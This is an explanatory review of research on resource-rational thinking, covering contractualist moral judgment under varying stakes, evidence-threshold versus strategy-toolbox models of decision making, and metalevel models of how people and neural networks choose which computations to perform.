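Someone who thinks harder about a moral problem can use virtual bargaining instead of adding up consequences. This means imagining what the people affected would agree to if they could discuss it. *Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, gives the example of a hungry person who knows that a co-worker keeps granola bars in her desk. They can decide whether to take one by imagining what she would say. Doctors use similar reasoning when they presume that an unconscious accident victim would consent to treatment.

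Contractualist theories base morality on what rational people would agree to for their mutual benefit. Levine and colleagues turn this into a theory of how people think, called resource-rational contractualism. Ideally, everyone affected would negotiate each case, but this is rarely practical, so people use approximations that take less effort. They can imagine the negotiation, recall what people agreed to in the past, or settle on something reusable, such as a rule about tipping or an understanding of how much weight each person's welfare should get. On this view, following rules and weighing consequences are both ways to approximate the negotiation.

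The costs include social effort as well as thinking time, since negotiating over every small favour would soon wear out a friendship. A person is supposed to choose the method that best balances these costs against the mutual benefit it would bring.

To illustrate what rational people would agree to, Levine and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, the division that makes the product of everyone's gains as large as possible. Suppose two people have to divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second:

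| Tokens (first, second) | Gains | Sum of gains | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10 | $0, $20 | **20** | 0 |
| 4, 6 | $4, $12 | 16 | 48 |
| 5, 5 | $5, $10 | 15 | **50** |
| 6, 4 | $6, $8 | 14 | 48 |

Someone who wanted the greatest total benefit would give every token to the second person. The first person would never agree to that, and the bargaining solution is an equal split.

Some evidence suggests that people judge this way. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) asked participants about a person who could earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour was out of reach. Under a virtual bargaining model, taking the money is acceptable if the neighbour's share is large enough that they would have agreed. This model explained participants' judgments better than models based on rules or on outcomes, but the result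 doesn't show whether people use virtual bargaining only when it is worth the effort.

### Raising the stakes

Wu, Ren and colleagues tested this in *Resource-rational moral judgment* by varying the stakes in two dilemmas. In the first, a doctor at an urgent care clinic faces a line of ten patients. The simple rule is to treat whoever came first, but the first patient never has the worst symptoms. Symptoms ranged from low to medium severity in the low-stakes version and from medium to high in the high-stakes version.

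In the second dilemma, a stranger offers a man called Hank $50,000 or $5 million, depending on the version, to paint ten neighbours' front doors blue. The simple rule is to leave other people's property alone. A person using virtual bargaining might let Hank accept if he shares enough of the money.

Each of the 200 participants read one version of one dilemma, so there were 50 in each group. They rated how acceptable it would be to follow the rule and to break it, from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable). The averages were:

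| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the first patient in line | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Treat someone else first | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Turn the stranger away | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Accept the offer | 4.4 | 5.3 |

All four averages moved in the predicted direction. The largest change, in the rating for treating the first patient, was close to one standard deviation. The rating for turning the stranger away dropped by about a third of a standard deviation, which just reached significance on a one-sided test. Even with $5 million on offer, participants on average found it more acceptable to refuse than to accept.

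Participants also said whom the doctor should treat first, or how much Hank should pay each neighbour if he accepted. When the stakes were higher, more participants chose a patient with worse symptoms, and a distinct group said Hank should pay the neighbours half the money in total.

Wu and colleagues put the same questions to three older language models. GPT-4's ratings mostly shifted with the stakes as people's did, but it always chose the first patient when asked whom to treat. The stakes had little effect on the responses of GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems should also make this trade-off between effort and accuracy.

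### Does a different answer mean a different method?

Wu and colleagues inferred people's method of judgment only from their answers. Higher stakes could have changed the answers without changing the method.

They borrowed the idea of varying the stakes from studies of other kinds of thinking. In one of these, from 2017, Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman found that people used a more demanding learning strategy when a multiplier raised the rewards. Multiplying every payoff by the same number makes thinking more valuable but doesn't change the best choice, so a change in behaviour suggests that people are thinking differently.

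The moral dilemmas are harder to interpret. When the offer to Hank rises from $50,000 to $5 million, each neighbour's equal share rises from $2,500 to $250,000, while the harm to their doors stays the same. Someone who imagined the negotiation just as carefully in both versions would be more confident that the neighbours would agree to the larger offer, and could judge it more acceptable for Hank to take it for that reason alone.

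Wu and colleagues kept the gap in severity between the first patient and the sickest one the same in both versions of the clinic case, but the gap in harm from waiting may have been larger in the second. An hour's wait might cause a moderately ill patient some discomfort but kill a gravely ill one. If so, a person who weighed the consequences in both versions would have more reason to break the rule in the second.

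Some philosophers hold that a moral rule applies until the consequences of following it become bad enough, a view called threshold deontology. Someone who judges this way has to check the consequences every time, so the stakes affect their verdict but not how hard they think. Wu and colleagues object that this rival view leaves out judgments based on agreement, such as the equal splits. Their theory does cover more cases, but a defender of thresholds could easily add that property rules give way when everyone would gain enough.

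The equal splits are also ambiguous. Wu and colleagues treat them as a sign of virtual bargaining, but Levine and colleagues describe a norm, common to many cultures, of dividing windfalls fifty-fifty, which takes hardly any thought to apply. The Nash solution also doesn't clearly imply that the neighbours should get half. If all eleven people have to agree, value money equally and don't mind the paint, each gets an eleventh, so the neighbours get 91% between them. They get half only if Hank makes a separate deal over each door or if the neighbours bargain as a single party.

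Agrawal and Danks face a similar problem with the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to share with another, who has to accept the decision. People generally give away a smaller proportion when the sum is larger. Agrawal and Danks suggest that larger sums make it worthwhile to reconsider the norm of fairness. But a larger sum is also more tempting, and someone can give in to temptation without much deliberation.

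High stakes don't always make people abandon a rule, either. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) describes *Terror*, a play about a pilot who disobeys orders and shoots down a hijacked airliner, killing 164 people to protect a stadium holding 70,000. About 36% of audience members found him guilty. They may have applied the rule against killing without much thought, but careful thought could have led them to the same verdict. Maier and colleagues point out that the passengers might have stopped the hijackers themselves, and that excusing the pilot could weaken a norm that protects everyone.

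Time would be better evidence of how people reach a moral verdict than the verdict itself. If people follow rules to save time, those who abandon a rule at high stakes should take longer to answer. People should also abandon rules more often at low stakes when they have no other use for their time. Someone who abandons a rule only when the stakes pass a fixed threshold has no reason to do either.

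Wu and colleagues suggest testing people under time limits or prompting them to think longer. Earlier experiments with time pressure and other mental loads had mixed results. In some, people under pressure made fewer judgments based on consequences, but in others the pressure had no effect or even the opposite effect.

### Who switches?

Each participant in Wu and colleagues' experiment saw only one level of stakes, so the averages can't show whether anyone would switch methods if the stakes changed. In *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a cognitive model to study individual differences. Participants judged a case they could settle by following a standard rule or by imagining what two people would agree to.

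About a third of the participants behaved as the theory predicts, using the rule when the stakes were low and virtual bargaining when they were high. Another third fitted a model in which people always follow the rule, and the remaining third fitted one in which they always bargain. Trujillo and colleagues also tested a model in which people use the more demanding method when less is at stake, but it did not fit the data.

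It is tempting to conclude that the theory is right about a third of people. But the other two-thirds might also be weighing benefits against costs. In Agrawal and Danks's example, thinking is worth 1 unit at low stakes (N = 1) and 100 units at high stakes (N = 100):

| Cost of thinking | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | Think | Think |
| 5 units | Follow the rule | Think |
| 200 units | Follow the rule | Follow the rule |

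People who weigh reasoning time against expected utility differently could therefore produce all three patterns, so the theory rules out very little. Only evidence that people think harder when less is at stake would clearly contradict it, and few rival theories predict that they do. Threshold deontology, for example, also implies that people will break rules at high stakes and not at low ones.

Someone who never bargains may find bargaining too much effort, or may believe that the rule is binding whatever the stakes. As with the fits to risky choice, raising the stakes much further could distinguish these two explanations.

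### Learning from how things turn out

Maier and colleagues asked where people's preferences for one method or the other come from. Across four experiments, 2,328 participants worked through a series of realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and cost–benefit reasoning favoured the other. Cost–benefit reasoning here means a simple comparison of how many people the obvious outcomes would affect and how likely those outcomes are.

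After each decision, participants read what happened next. For one group, the cost–benefit option always turned out well and the rule option badly. For the other group, it was the other way round. In the first experiment, the share of people who chose the cost–benefit option changed as follows over 13 choices:

| Which option turned out well | First choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cost–benefit | 51.8% | 68.2% |
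| Rule | 55.7% | 44.3% |

The groups started about four percentage points apart and ended 24 points apart in the opposite direction. That is a large difference after so little experience, although many people in both groups still chose the option that kept turning out badly.

Participants couldn't have succeeded just by learning to act or to hold back, because the cost–benefit option sometimes meant doing something, such as pushing a man, and sometimes meant not doing it. Maier and colleagues compared models of the learning and found that many participants had learned about the two methods in general rather than about particular actions. What they learned carried over to decisions about donating real money. In the fourth experiment, it carried over to a study that participants believed other researchers were running, so they were probably not just trying to please the experimenters.

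In one of the models, a person keeps a value for each method and updates it after every decision:

new value = old value + α · (moral evaluation − old value)

The moral evaluation is how right or wrong the decision now seems to the person, and α sets how fast they learn. Suppose the value of cost–benefit reasoning starts at 0, α is 0.2, and the person rates two decisions in a row at +10. The value rises to 2 and then to 3.6, so they become more likely to use cost–benefit reasoning next time. In another version, the person estimates the probability that each method will lead to a good outcome.

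These models are closer to SSL than to Lieder and Griffiths's model. Because they leave out the features of the dilemma, they can't explain how someone would learn to follow rules in small matters and reason carefully in large ones.

The values also leave out time. Maier and colleagues have good evidence that people learn how well a way of judging turns out, which is one half of the VOC formula, but they did not test whether people weigh this against how long the judging takes. They also don't assume that everyone who chose the cost–benefit option reasoned about costs and benefits.

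### What makes a moral answer a good one?

Payne and colleagues could score strategies for choosing gambles by their expected payoff in dollars. Moral judgments have no such agreed payoff, so the best strategy depends on what the researcher counts as success.

Suppose someone has to divide the ten tokens and can follow the rule "split everything evenly" or spend time worth $2 working out a better division. By the Nash standard, the rule already gives the best division, so thinking longer wastes time. If the aim is the greatest total benefit, the rule yields $15 and the best division yields $20, so thinking gains $5 at a cost of $2, and a person who splits the tokens evenly has stopped too soon.

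Researchers use different standards. Levine and colleagues use mutual benefit. Agrawal and Danks assume that the right action is the one with the best consequences, but only for convenience, and they say other moral theories could be used instead. In *What is Morality for?*, a commentary on Levine and colleagues' article, Lieder, Cheung and Maier compare contractualism with two alternatives. Global consequentialism judges rules and motives, as well as actions, by their consequences. Expected choiceworthiness weighs each moral theory's recommendations by how likely the theory is to be true.

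Mutual benefit often seems to be the wrong standard for describing what people believe. Levine and colleagues describe a worker who accepts terrible pay and conditions because there is no better option. Both sides gain from the deal, and the Nash solution favours whichever side can more easily walk away, but many people think the arrangement is wrong. Levine and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't straightforwardly explain this reaction. They also exclude condemnation of acts that harm nobody from the theory.

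In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd argues that these exceptions are more common than Levine and colleagues admit. Animals and future people can't bargain, but most people think we can wrong them. Lloyd adds that theories based on rules or consequences can explain more moral judgments than Levine and colleagues allow.

*The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which moral process a person uses, partly because quick, habitual judgments persist and influence other judgments. Levine and colleagues respond to 27 commentaries in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026). They say the criticism helped clarify the theory's limitations, and they revise some of their ideas.

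Maier and colleagues use each participant's moral evaluation as the payoff, which avoids having to choose a standard. This works well for studying learning, but it makes the payoff depend on the moral views that the theory is supposed to explain. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong may see a truthful answer end badly and still think they did the right thing, so they learn nothing from the bad outcome. Only 61% of participants said the outcomes were a good reflection of whether they had made the right decision.

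Researchers could make the payoff less arbitrary by first asking people for their considered judgments, with plenty of time and no reward for finishing early. They could then test how closely each person's quick judgments match their considered ones, and whether people spend more time on cases where the quick method tends to fail.

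## Do people choose whole strategies, or one mental step at a time?

Lieder and Griffiths assume that people pick a complete strategy and then carry it out. In the moral theories, rule-following and virtual bargaining are also complete strategies. But someone who checks one attribute on one problem and six on the next may not have changed strategies. They may use a single strategy that sometimes stops sooner, or they may decide after each piece of information whether to look at another. Some researchers also doubt that people compare the values of strategies at all.

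### One tool that adjusts

In 2005, Ben Newell proposed replacing the toolbox metaphor with that of an adjustable spanner. He suggested that people always gather evidence the same way, and the width of the spanner's jaws represents how much evidence they want before deciding. Newell, Collins and Lee (2007), in *Adjusting the Spanner*, tested a model in which a person checks clues in order of validity and adds up the logarithm of each clue's odds of being right, until the total for one option reaches a threshold.

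Their participants judged which of two women was more likely to belong to a secret society, using six items of clothing as clues. On one of the test pairs, the evidence adds up like this:

| Clue (validity) | Favours | Weight | Running total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (97%) | A | 3.48 | 3.48 |
| 2 (90%) | B | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 3 (82%) | B | 1.52 | −0.24 |
| 4 (64%) | B | 0.58 | −0.81 |
| 5 (56%) | A | 0.24 | −0.57 |
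| 6 (55%) | A | 0.20 | −0.37 |

Someone with a threshold of 3 stops after the first clue and picks A, just as they would with TTB. Someone with a threshold of 4 never reaches that threshold, so they go through all six clues and pick B. On other problems, a threshold in between could lead someone to stop after two or three clues.

Of the 47 participants, 12 consistently made the choices TTB predicts, and 8 chose as if they had weighed everything. Another 9 followed one of these patterns when the clothing was described in words and the other when it was shown in pictures. The remaining 18 were inconsistent. TTB alone matched 53% of choices, while a model that assigned people high or low thresholds, which could differ between words and pictures, matched 87%.

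This is good evidence that people differ, but it doesn't favour the spanner over the toolbox. On these test pairs, every threshold leads to either TTB's choice or the choice based on all the clues, so a toolbox containing those two strategies could match the same 87%. Bröder and Newell (2008) acknowledge in *Challenging some common beliefs* that any apparent change of strategy could be a change of threshold, and the reverse. They also report that across 11 experimental conditions, more people used TTB where it paid better relative to weighing all the clues (a correlation of 0.83). But people who lowered their thresholds when extra information wasn't worth buying would produce the same trend.

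Researchers can learn more by observing when people stop searching. In *Toolbox or Adjustable Spanner*, Söllner and Bröder (2016) ran three experiments in which participants saw some of the information at the start and could uncover the rest. The visible information favoured one option more strongly on some problems than on others. A person with an evidence threshold should decide immediately if the visible evidence exceeds it and otherwise keep searching, whereas a person using TTB should stop at the first clue that separates the options, however weak that clue is.

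Most participants stopped searching as if they had a threshold for how much evidence they needed. Söllner (2015), in *Contrasting frameworks of multi-attribute decision making*, reports that people decided immediately more often when the visible evidence was stronger, which the toolbox strategies did not predict for these problems. In another of Söllner's studies, seeing valid information that a frugal strategy would ignore changed participants' choices, searches and confidence.

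These results count against strategies with rigid stopping rules. They count less against the VOC rule, because strong visible evidence reduces the benefit of searching further. Someone who treats the strength of that evidence as a feature of the problem could learn to pick a quick strategy when the evidence is strong.

Krefeld-Schwalb, Donkin and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical comparison of the adjustable spanner and the adaptive toolbox models*, favoured the toolbox, even though Newell was a co-author. In two experiments where all the information was in view, the toolbox model predicted choices better than the spanner model, including choices that had not been used to fit the models. People seemed to switch between using as little information as possible and using all of it, whereas the spanner model also allows any amount in between. But simulations showed that the two models are hard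 to tell apart from choices alone, and their predictions clearly differed in only a small subset of cases.

The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Söllner and Bröder could see when participants stopped uncovering information, but when everything is already in view, researchers can't tell from people's choices when they stopped taking it in.

Showing people all the information at once may also make thorough strategies much faster. *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* recounts Glöckner and Betsch's finding that people could take only about 1.5 seconds to choose as if they had weighed all the information. Adding an attribute could speed them up if it made the information more coherent. Glöckner and Betsch concluded that people process the information in parallel. If so, counting elementary operations greatly overestimates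 how long weighing everything takes, and heuristics would save too little time to justify much loss of accuracy. However, Söllner found that this parallel model no longer described most people's decisions once they had to search for information.

The spanner model still allows a trade-off between benefit and time, because a person whose time is valuable can set a lower threshold. It has no separate strategies, so nobody has to predict how each one would perform, which Newell and colleagues see as an advantage. But a person still has to decide how much evidence is worth gathering, and Newell and colleagues leave open how the threshold depends on what is at stake. Hausmann and Läge (2008) measured each person's threshold, which they called the desired level of confidence, in experiments on horse-race betting. Their threshold model had an advantage over a rule of always stopping after one reason.

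### Deciding after every step

A person could also apply the cost–benefit rule to each mental step. After reading one payoff, they could ask whether reading another is worth the time, and which one to read. Researchers describe this problem as a metalevel Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a series of choices in which each action brings a reward or cost and changes the situation, and the current situation contains everything relevant to the next choice. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, define the metalevel version by four things:

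- The states are the person's possible beliefs, b, such as how much each gamble is probably worth.
- The actions are the computations, c, that the person can perform, plus the option of stopping.
- The transition probabilities give the chance that a computation will change one belief into another.
- The rewards are −λ for each computation, where λ is its cost, and the expected utility of the best-looking option when the person stops.

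The value of computation now applies to a single step:

VOC(c, b) = expected payoff from doing c and then continuing optimally − expected payoff from stopping now

The first payoff is net of the costs of c and any later computations. Stopping has a VOC of zero, so the best policy is to keep performing the computation with the highest VOC until none is positive. The earlier formula scored a whole strategy before the person began, whereas here the person reconsiders after every result.

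Working out the best way to continue is difficult, and the shortcut of treating the next computation as the last can make people stop too early. Suppose someone has to predict whether a share price will rise or fall, earning 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong. Each moment of thought brings to mind one hint, "up" or "down". They start with no idea how strongly the hints will lean either way, so after u "up" hints and d "down" hints, the probability of a rise is (u + 1) / (u + d + 2).

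The first hint is "up". The probability of a rise is now 2/3, so predicting one is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33 points on average. A second hint can't raise this average. If it is also "up", the person makes the same prediction. If it is "down", the hints are tied, and predicting a rise is still as good as predicting a fall. Someone who looks only one step ahead therefore stops, however little a hint costs.

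A third hint can change the prediction, though, if the first two disagree:

| Plan after the first hint | Expected payoff before costs | Expected number of further hints |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.33 | 0 |
| Get one more hint | 0.33 | 1 |
| Get one more, and another if they are tied | 0.40 | 1.33 |

The last plan adds 1/15 of a point and uses 4/3 more hints on average, so it is worthwhile if the penalty per hint is less than 0.05 points. In simulations of this problem where more than one hint was worth considering, a policy that took account of later steps earned 20% more on average than one that looked only one step ahead.

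Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret*, describe the same difficulty in programs that choose moves by simulating how a game might continue. A single simulation often can't change which move looks best, so it appears to have no value, even though several together would be worth running.

Choosing whole strategies avoids this mistake. A person who knows how well WADD usually performs judges it by its final answer, even if most of its steps are useless by themselves. But this person continues to the end even when an early result makes the remaining steps pointless. Someone who decides step by step, and looks far enough ahead, can avoid both mistakes.

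### Where people look when choosing a snack

Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021) tested this theory in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, using eye-movement recordings from two earlier experiments. Participants rated 70 snacks and then made 100 choices among snacks they liked. One experiment offered two snacks at a time and the other three.

The model treats looking at a snack as thinking about it. Every tenth of a second, a person gets a noisy impression of how much they would like the snack they are looking at, and updates their estimate of its value by Bayes' rule. Each impression carries a small penalty, and switching to another snack adds a further one. The person has to decide where to look and when to stop and choose.

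Another impression of a snack is useful only if it might change the choice, so it is best to look at snacks whose values are still uncertain and close to those of the alternatives. With three snacks, this usually means focusing on the two that seem best, since the third is unlikely to overtake them. With only two, another impression of either could change the decision, so it doesn't matter which currently looks better.

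Callaway and colleagues fitted the model to half of the trials and tested it on the other half, using the same settings for both experiments. When people chose among three snacks, they initially looked at the worst one about as often as expected by chance, then looked at it less and less. When they chose between two, this decline didn't occur. The model predicted both patterns. The gradual decline suggests that people were responding to estimates they formed while deciding, because if their gaze simply went to the snacks they liked most, they should have avoided the worst one from the start.

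People also tended to look at snacks they had spent less time on, as the model predicted. After looking at two of the three snacks, they were more likely to return to the first instead of looking at the third if they had rated the first highly.

Other predictions were less accurate. People nearly always looked at both snacks in a pair, while the simulated people more often chose after looking at only one. With three snacks, the simulated people's first looks were too short, and they took too long over difficult choices. A rival model fitted some of the eye movements better, but it drew the length and location of each look from the recorded data instead of explaining them.

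In the fitted model, each second of looking carries a penalty of about 4% of a standard deviation in the value of the snacks. Moving to another snack carries the same penalty as looking for another quarter of a second. Callaway and colleagues inferred these penalties from the eye movements, whereas the chess researchers measured the penalty for time separately. The fit therefore shows that people look around as if each moment carried a penalty, but not that they use the right penalty. The study also didn't compare the model with a toolbox, so it can't show that people decide this way when the options have many attributes.

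### When heuristics emerge

Lieder and Griffiths had to give their simulated people a list of strategies to choose from. In a metalevel Markov decision process, researchers specify only the possible mental steps and a penalty for each, and a heuristic emerges if the best sequence of steps matches it.

This is how the algorithm in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* found its heuristics. Each problem had six gambles with four possible outcomes. The researchers varied the price of opening a box, the range of the payoffs and how evenly the probabilities were spread across 50 conditions in total. Participants faced the same problems as the algorithm.

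TTB and WADD each emerged in some conditions, as did two heuristics that researchers had not described before. In one, the person checks the payoffs for the most probable outcome and stops at the first gamble that pays enough. In the other, they check some or all of those payoffs, then check the most promising gambles' payoffs for the second most probable outcome.

People used all four strategies, and sometimes chose at random without opening any boxes. Like the computer's solutions, they relied on TTB more when one outcome was much more likely than the others. When the stakes were higher, they more often went on to check the second outcome. But when the probabilities were fairly even, many people chose at random where it would have been better to look further.

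Participants generally opened too few boxes. That may be less of a mistake than it seems, because the computer's solutions counted only the fee for each box. Combining the payoffs also takes a person time and effort, and someone who took that into account would open fewer boxes.

Heuristics that emerge in this way are patterns in what people do, and don't show how people came to do it. Someone who decides on each click separately can open the same boxes as someone who has picked TTB from a toolbox. Stopping early after seeing a high payoff looks more like step-by-step choice, but someone who defends the toolbox view could add the new heuristics to the toolbox.

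The theory drops the assumption that people commit to a strategy in advance. In the theory, they still weigh the benefit of thinking against the time it takes, but they do so at every step. This makes the regress objection more pressing, since each step now requires its own decision about thinking.

### Networks that learn what to compute

Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, show how a brain might make these decisions without calculating the VOC each time. They trained recurrent neural networks, whose activity feeds back into the network and preserves information from one moment to the next. At each moment, a network could either make a choice or perform a "mental action", such as getting another impression of a snack. It lost points for each mental action and earned points for good choices. Training gradually strengthened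 the connections that led to higher totals. They then fixed the connections, so the network could adapt to a new problem only through changes in its activity.

On the snack problems, the networks learned to return to snacks they had sampled less and, when there were three, to neglect the worst one over time. Nobody had programmed them to track averages or uncertainty, yet Chen and colleagues could read both from the networks' activity almost perfectly.

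They also compared the networks with recordings from macaques choosing between two pictures that stood for different rewards. Activity in the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, switched back and forth between representing the values of the two pictures. The networks' activity did the same. In both, it switched more often before wrong choices and less often when the chosen picture was worth a lot.

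In a harder task, people had 15 seconds to find a good route through a branching map, and they had to look at each point to see its reward. Both people and the networks tended to explore further along routes that had given high rewards so far. People also looked back at the previous point more often than chance would predict, but the networks did not.

These networks answer the regress objection well. During training, a single network learns to take in the result of one step and select the next, so it needs no second controller to choose its steps. But the networks learned only when to use a memory or a simulation, not how to remember or simulate. Chen and colleagues supplied those mental actions ready-made. When a network requested an impression of a snack, for example, a separate program provided it. The networks' resemblance to brain activity also doesn't show that brains learn the same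 way, particularly since the researchers adjusted the networks' randomness for each task, partly to match the data.

### Does the brain compare values at all?

The trained networks can select a mental action without first working out what each one is worth. They produce a tendency to perform each action, and training has raised or lowered these tendencies according to the rewards that followed. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv have used learning methods of this kind to argue against the idea that the brain ranks options on a common scale of value. Sripada (2026) describes their argument and replies to it in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*.

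A good player of rock-paper-scissors learns to make each move a third of the time. Hayden and Niv argue that the player can use these proportions to choose moves without knowing what any move is worth. Similarly, in their view, someone who uses a heuristic to eliminate gambles one outcome at a time can decide without working out an overall value for any gamble.

Different systems in the brain may also produce answers that can't be compared directly. Suppose one system estimates that option A is worth 12 units and B is worth 4, while another produces only a choice, B. That choice can't be weighed against the estimates because they share no common scale.

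Sripada replies that a person can still compare the systems by how accurate, quick and demanding each has been. Similarly, someone who uses a heuristic must first select it, and Sripada cites Lieder and Griffiths's experiments as evidence that people do this by learning the value of each strategy. So a person may use values to pick a heuristic, then use the heuristic to choose between the gambles without calculating their overall values.

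Kool, Gershman and Cushman's work on multiplied rewards provides further support, because people switched to the more demanding way of learning only in tasks where it improved their results. If people thought harder whenever more was at stake, they would have done so in the other tasks too.

Sripada's reply shows that using heuristics is compatible with comparing values, but it doesn't prove that people must compare values to pick a heuristic. A person could learn a direct tendency to use LEX when one outcome is very likely and WADD when the probabilities are even, just as the networks learned which step to take next. Sripada would still count this as using a common scale, because the rewards that shaped the tendency had to be comparable during learning. But Hayden and Niv could accept that and still deny that people compare values when they choose.

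On their view, the benefit-minus-time-cost rule could still describe the habits people develop with enough experience, but it would no longer describe how they think when selecting a strategy.

The test that Lieder and Griffiths proposed, in which speed or accuracy suddenly becomes less valuable, could also help settle this dispute. Someone who relies only on learned tendencies should keep using the old strategy until enough bad results weaken the habit, so an immediate switch would suggest that people compare values. The change has to be unfamiliar, because someone who had often practised under both conditions could have learned a separate habit for each.
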